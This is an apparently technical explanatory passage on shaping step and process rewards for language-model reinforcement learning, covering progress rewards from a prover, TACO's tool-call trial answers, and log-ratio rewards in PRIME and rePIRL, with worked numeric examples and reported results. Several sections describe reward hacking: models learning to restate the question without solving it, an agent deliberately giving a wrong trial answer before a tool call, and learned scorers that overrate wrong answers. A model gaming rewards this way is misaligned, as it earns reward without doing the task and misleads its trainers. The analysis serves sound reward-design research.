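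Han and Hu also identify a case in which even a constant reward affects training. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model often compute slightly different probabilities. Trainers compensate by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two, and they often clip extreme ratios. Suppose, to exaggerate the gap, that the generating software gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the training software gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The correct weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and with these a constant reward of 1 pulls the model equally towards both tokens, by 0.16 on average. If the software clips the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2, the pulls become 0.12 and 0.32, so the model drifts towards the second token although both earn the same reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes a constant that all answers share, but past bonuses differ between prefixes, so with clipped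 weights they can alter the average update as well as its noise.

Pooling all rewards before normalising them can undo the equal totals. Suppose a group contains correct answers of 4 and 20 steps and a wrong answer of 2 steps, with step rewards that add up to zero in each. If the step and correctness rewards are pooled, the mean per step is 2/26, or about 0.077. Subtracting this from every step lowers the three totals from 1, 1 and 0 to 0.69, −0.54 and −0.15, so the short wrong answer ranks above the long correct one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, identify the mixing of step and outcome rewards as a general problem in GRPO and normalise the two separately. Step rewards that add up to zero in every answer then have a group mean of zero, so normalising them changes only their scale.

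## Step rewards whose total is itself a score of the finished answer

Mean subtraction makes the bonuses of every answer add up to the same number. Unequal totals also leave the best policy unchanged if they equal a positive multiple of the outcome reward plus a constant. Designers have found two ways to get such totals from rewards they can compute before the answer is finished. They can reward changes in the estimated chance of success, or compare the probabilities that two language models assign to each token. Both methods deliberately give finished answers different potentials, so the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if those potentials are related to the outcome reward in this way.

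### Paying for a change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure progress towards a correct answer. They estimate the probability V(s) that a second model, the prover, reaches a correct answer when it continues from a prefix s. The reward for a step from s to s′ is V(s′) − V(s), known in reinforcement learning as the advantage of the step under the prover.

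V is a potential, and at a finished answer there is nothing left to write, so V(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In other words, V(y) = R(y), and the step rewards add up to R(y) − V(prompt). If the designer adds them to the outcome reward with weight α, the total is

R(y) + α[R(y) − V(prompt)] = (1 + α)R(y) − αV(prompt).

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking. Suppose the prover opens with A or B equally often, and finishes correctly 80% of the time after A and 30% of the time after B, so its chance of finishing correctly from the prompt is 0.55. Writing A earns 0.25 and writing B earns −0.25. A correct ending then earns 0.2 after A and 0.7 after B, so both correct answers total 0.45. A wrong ending earns −0.8 after A and −0.3 after B, so both wrong answers total −0.55.

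The prover's skill doesn't matter for this result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards, even without a separate outcome reward. The expected sum of the prover's advantages along the trained model's runs equals the model's expected outcome minus the prover's. Since the prover's expected outcome is a constant, the policies that maximize the expected sum also maximize the expected outcome. The proof also covers environments with random replies, where the equality holds on average but not necessarily in each run.

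### Errors in the estimate

A designer has only an estimate of V, and its errors cancel everywhere except at finished answers. Suppose the estimator gives 0.3 to a correct answer in unusual notation and 0.95 to a fluent wrong one. Leaving out the constant for the prompt, the totals at α = 1 are 1.3 for the correct answer and 0.95 for the wrong one. At α = 2 they are 1.6 and 1.9. The wrong answer scores higher once α exceeds 1/0.65, or about 1.54. Because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, no wrong answer can score higher than a correct one when α is below 1, although correct answers with different estimates no longer tie.

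A designer who has an answer checker can avoid this by using its verdict as the potential of the finished answer. This works only if the software uses the same estimate of a prefix when the model reaches it and when the model leaves it. A network that directly predicts the change in potential at each step doesn't guarantee that these estimates match. If it overrates every step by 0.01, a 200-step answer gains an extra 2, twice the reward for being correct.

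Jia and colleagues bound the loss that the network's errors can cause. Let ε be the network's mean squared error over some sample of steps, H the number of steps in an answer, and C the largest factor by which any policy can take a step more often than it occurs in the sample. A policy that is best for the predicted advantages then loses at most 2H√(Cε) in expected outcome. The bound is weak for text, because for any given step there is a policy that takes it with certainty. Siboni's miniature tree has 5,460 possible steps, so C is at least 5,460. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 over six steps, the typical error, √ε, would have to be at most about 0.0001.

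The same difficulty limits their main theorem, which states that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. The theorem assumes that the data cover the individual steps well. But the last state of a text contains the whole text, so covering every step amounts to covering every answer, as they acknowledge when they discuss training on preferences.

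### Rewarding the chance itself

Several earlier methods rewarded a step with the chance of success after it, V(s′), and not with the change. In text, V(s′) is the action value of the step under the prover. The sum is then

V(s₁) + V(s₂) + … + V(y),

in which nothing cancels, so it grows with the number of steps as a sum of raw step scores does. Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 90% of the time from any sensible prefix. Ten restatements of the question followed by a wrong ending earn 9, while a correct solution in two steps earns 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. If the designer pays for changes, each further restatement earns 0 and the wrong ending earns −0.9. Setlur and colleagues saw this happen in training. With action values from strong provers as rewards, the models learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

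Jia and colleagues prove that using action values as step rewards can lead to a suboptimal policy even in a model where every run has the same number of steps. For example, suppose opening A leads only to answers worth 0.6, while opening B leads to a perfect answer worth 1 and a useless one worth 0. The prover finds the perfect answer only 10% of the time after B, so V is 0.6 after A and 0.1 after B. The action values add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 along A and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the perfect answer along B, so a learner with no other reward would choose A. If the prover picks its opening at random, V(prompt) is 0.35, and the advantages add up to 0.25 along A and 0.65 for the perfect answer along B, which correctly ranks the perfect answer higher.

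The example depends on the partial score of 0.6. The highest sum of exact action values always belongs to a correct answer if outcomes are only 0 or 1, all answers have the same number of steps, and the prover gives every text some probability. This is because any prefix with a positive chance of success has a continuation that keeps the chance positive to the end, and leaving that continuation gives up reward.

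### Why progress rewards can change what a model learns

The safety of the advantages seems to make them useless. If the learner credits a step with all the rewards from that step on, the credit at prefix s is

(1 + α)R(y) − αV(s).

V(s) is a baseline, so on average the update is the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + α, whichever prover the designer chose. Yet Setlur and colleagues report large gains over outcome rewards. Their algorithm doesn't use this credit. It evaluates the prover's advantages at prefixes written by the previous version of the model and treats those prefixes as fixed. A step therefore receives no credit for advantages later in the answer, and its credit is

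Q(s, a) + α[V(s′) − V(s)],

where Q(s, a) is the trained model's own chance of success after the step. The later changes, which would have cancelled V(s′), are missing, so the prover's prospects at the next prefix influence the update. (With this credit, action values and advantages have the same average effect, because V(s) is the same for every step the model could take at s.)

If the prover is the model being trained, the extra term only rescales the update, as Setlur and colleagues point out. A different prover can change the update's direction. Suppose the model succeeds 70% of the time after A and 80% after B, while the prover succeeds 60% of the time after A and 20% after B. Without the shared V(prompt) term, the credits at α = 1 are 1.3 for A and 1.0 for B. Training then favours A, although the model currently succeeds more often after B.

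For text with outcomes of 0 or 1, exact values and a learner that can represent any policy, this bias doesn't lead to wrong answers in the end. At the last step, a correct ending always gets more credit than a wrong one. Once the model finishes correctly wherever it can, Q is 1 for every step that leaves a correct continuation and 0 for every other step. The prover can't succeed after those other steps either, so they can't get the higher credit. But among openings that can lead to a correct answer, credit is still higher for those from which the prover succeeds more often. Some correct answers therefore stop being optimal, so policy invariance fails, as it did for the thinking score.

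Setlur and colleagues want this influence because it can reinforce a step that brought the prover closer to a solution, even when the model's answer fails. A suitable prover succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones. V barely changes if the prover is so weak that it fails after either kind of step, or so strong that it succeeds after either. Their theoretical bound on improvement grows with the variation in the prover's advantages and shrinks if those advantages conflict with the model's own.

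Setlur and colleagues suggest a best-of-K prover, which samples K answers from the model and succeeds if at least one is correct. If the model succeeds with probability p, the prover does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the model succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 15% after another, a difference of 0.10. The prover's success rates differ by 0.29 with K = 4, but by only 0.006 with K = 100. When they used the advantages to guide a search among partial solutions, K = 4 did better than 2 or 32.

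The reinforcement learning experiments used two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and competition mathematics problems. Compared with outcome rewards alone, adding the prover's advantages raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points and required about a sixth as many samples. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Each trained model outperformed this prover within a few updates, but the prover's advantages continued to help. The trained models also solved more of the hard problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Policy invariance doesn't explain these gains, since the summed advantages would have given the same average update direction as the outcome reward.

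### Trial answers before and after a tool call

*TACO* also rewards the change in score between trial answers given before and after a tool call. Its agents answer questions about images and can write code, for instance to enlarge part of a picture. They give the first trial answer, a₁, just before using a tool and the second, a₂, after seeing the result and reasoning about it. A checker gives each answer a score c(a), which is 1 if the answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the checker can't read an answer. The reward for using the tool is c(a₂) − c(a₁).

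The second trial answer is usually the final one, so c(a₂) is the outcome reward. The other term is not a constant, though. The software takes a₁ after the agent has already reasoned about the image, so a₁ depends on the agent's own earlier text. With weight α, and assuming that a₂ is the final answer, the total is

(1 + α)R(y) − αc(a₁).

The highest total, 1 + 2α, goes to an agent that reasons its way to a wrong trial answer and then answers correctly with the tool, while an agent that works out the correct answer before calling the tool has a total of 1. An agent whose final answer is wrong can't benefit in the same way, because its total is at most −1.

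*TACO* analyses a different trick, in which the agent writes its conclusion early so that both trial answers copy it. Both scores then rise together and their difference stays at zero. Rewarding the difference therefore protects against the agent raising the first score, but not against it lowering that score. The designer could remove the incentive to lower it by taking another trial answer a₀ at the prompt, before the agent has written anything, and adding c(a₁) − c(a₀) to the bonus. The total bonus would then be c(a₂) − c(a₀), which does not include a₁ but also would not measure what the tool itself contributed.

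The training procedure normalises this reward within groups and applies it to whole responses, including the reasoning before the tool call. This is partly why the paper offers its theorem only as a soundness argument. The procedure also gives the reward a weight of 0.15 and switches it off when the tool made a correct answer wrong. If every final answer in a group of tool-using responses is correct but half of the first trial answers were wrong, the correctness reward doesn't distinguish the responses, so the tool reward favours those whose first trial answers were wrong.

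The agent showed no sign of learning to hold back. Its responses shortened from about 720 to 640 tokens, and it averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best similar agent. When the developers rewarded the sum of the two trial scores instead of their difference, accuracy on five of the benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. This is good evidence against the sum, but weaker evidence of how much the difference adds, because the comparison didn't include a version with no tool reward and everything else unchanged. Changing the weight from 0.05 to 0.5 moved the twelve-benchmark average by at most 0.4 points.

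### Reading token rewards off two language models

Estimating a prover's chance of success requires many trial completions or a network trained on them. Log-ratio rewards need only two language models, a trained model π and the reference model π_ref from which it started. A token a at prefix s earns

β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)],

which is positive if training has made the token more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

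Rafailov and colleagues show what this reward measures when π is the best policy for a reward r under the usual penalty for drifting away from π_ref:

β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s).

V\*(s) is the highest value attainable from s onward, including the penalty, and it is zero at a finished answer. If r equals R(y) at the last token and zero before it, the log-ratios of an answer add up to R(y) − V\*(prompt).

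The same total follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under this penalty. The token ratios multiply to π(y)/π_ref(y), which by that formula equals exp(R(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the same for every answer to the prompt. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives R(y) − β log Z.

At an unfinished prefix s, V\*(s) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's completions of s. When β is large, this is close to the average of R, which is the reference model's chance of success. Log-ratio rewards are then close to progress rewards with the reference model as the prover. The table compares the two kinds of reward for the four endings, using the earlier prover as the reference model and β = 0.5. Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.

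| Ending | Change in chance: first step | Last step | Total | Log-ratio: first step | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.151 | 0.095 | 0.246 |
| A2 (wrong) | 0.25 | −0.80 | −0.55 | 0.151 | −0.905 | −0.754 |
| B1 (correct) | −0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.218 | 0.465 | 0.246 |
| B2 (wrong) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.55 | −0.218 | −0.535 | −0.754 |

With both rewards, a correct answer is ahead of a wrong one by exactly 1, whichever opening it has.

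No real model is exactly the best policy for the intended reward. Its log-ratios still add up to β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], but this total is the answer's score under the reward the model has actually learned. Rafailov and colleagues studied models trained by direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts a language model to human comparisons without training a separate reward model. In one example, they changed the salary and the seniority of the job in a correct summary of a post about a job interview. The log-ratios stood out at the incorrect tokens and stayed about the same for the others, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries.

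They also found that the learned score becomes unreliable when a search optimizes it too heavily. By their identity, searching for text to which the trained model assigns high probability is the same as searching for text with a high learned reward, penalty included. Keeping five candidate continuations during the search raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-preferred ones by 10% to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the rate fell.

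### A second judge of correctness

Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed log-ratios as process rewards that need no labels for individual steps, and Cui and colleagues (2025) built a training method, PRIME, on them. The scorer is a language model trained on whole answers with a cross-entropy loss, which raises the summed log-ratio of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Each token's log-ratio then serves as its process reward.

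Let S(y) be the summed log-ratio. Adding the token rewards to a correctness reward R(y) with weight w gives R(y) + wS(y), so both the answer checker and the learned scorer affect the finished answer's total. S would be harmless if it had one value for all correct answers and a lower one for all wrong answers. But it can vary widely, because with the usual form of the loss it estimates the log-odds that the answer is correct. A score of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95%, and a score of −1 to about 27%. Suppose R is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If a wrong answer scores 3 and a correct one scores −1, the wrong answer has the higher total when 3w > 1 − w, or w > 0.25.

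PRIME limits this risk by continuing to train the scorer on the current model's answers. If the model starts to write wrong answers that the scorer overrates, the checker marks them wrong and the next updates lower their scores. Until then, the model can still receive too much reward for them.

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize PRIME for relying on strong assumptions. They argue that the log-ratio can serve as both a process reward and an outcome reward only if the outcome reward is the total reward of the whole answer and each token's reward equals a change in value. If the label records only whether the final answer is correct, PRIME just distributes that label over the steps, so its rewards can't reflect any other merit, such as concise reasoning.

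The assumption about changes in value is mild if any potential can serve as the value, because every token reward on the tree is a change in its own running sum. It is strong only if the value must be the true expected reward. The other objection identifies a limit, but that limit is an advantage for a designer who wants only correct answers, because step rewards that only distributed the correctness label would leave the best policy unchanged. The risk in PRIME comes from the scorer's mistakes about finished answers, which the criticism doesn't address.

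Xian Wu and colleagues propose learning the process reward from expert solutions. They collected four expert solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 programming problems. Their method trains a reward network to score these solutions above the model's own failed attempts, then trains the model on a mixture of this reward and correctness, and repeats both steps. They compared it with PRIME and with training on correctness alone, using five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

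| Model | Benchmarks | Before training | Correctness alone | PRIME | *rePIRL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 28.4 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Programming | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 30.5 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Programming | 34.0 | 35.5 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

PRIME did better than correctness alone in two of the four averages and worse in the other two, so the second judge gave no consistent gain in these experiments. The models are small, and the developers of a competing method ran the comparison. PRIME also had no access to the expert solutions, but access alone doesn't explain *rePIRL*'s lead. Imitating the same solutions before training on correctness gave lower averages than *rePIRL* in all but one programming benchmark. The exception was LiveCodeBench with the larger model, where imitation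 followed by correctness training scored 28.8% and *rePIRL* scored 27.5%.

The *rePIRL* reward is also a learned score of the finished answer, but it measures resemblance to expert solutions, which can differ from correctness. Xian Wu and colleagues weight it at 0.05 or 0.1 relative to the outcome reward. In one experiment, they trained a new model on the learned reward without any correctness reward, adding a reward for answer format to keep the model from exploiting the learned one. The model came close to the performance of one trained on correctness.
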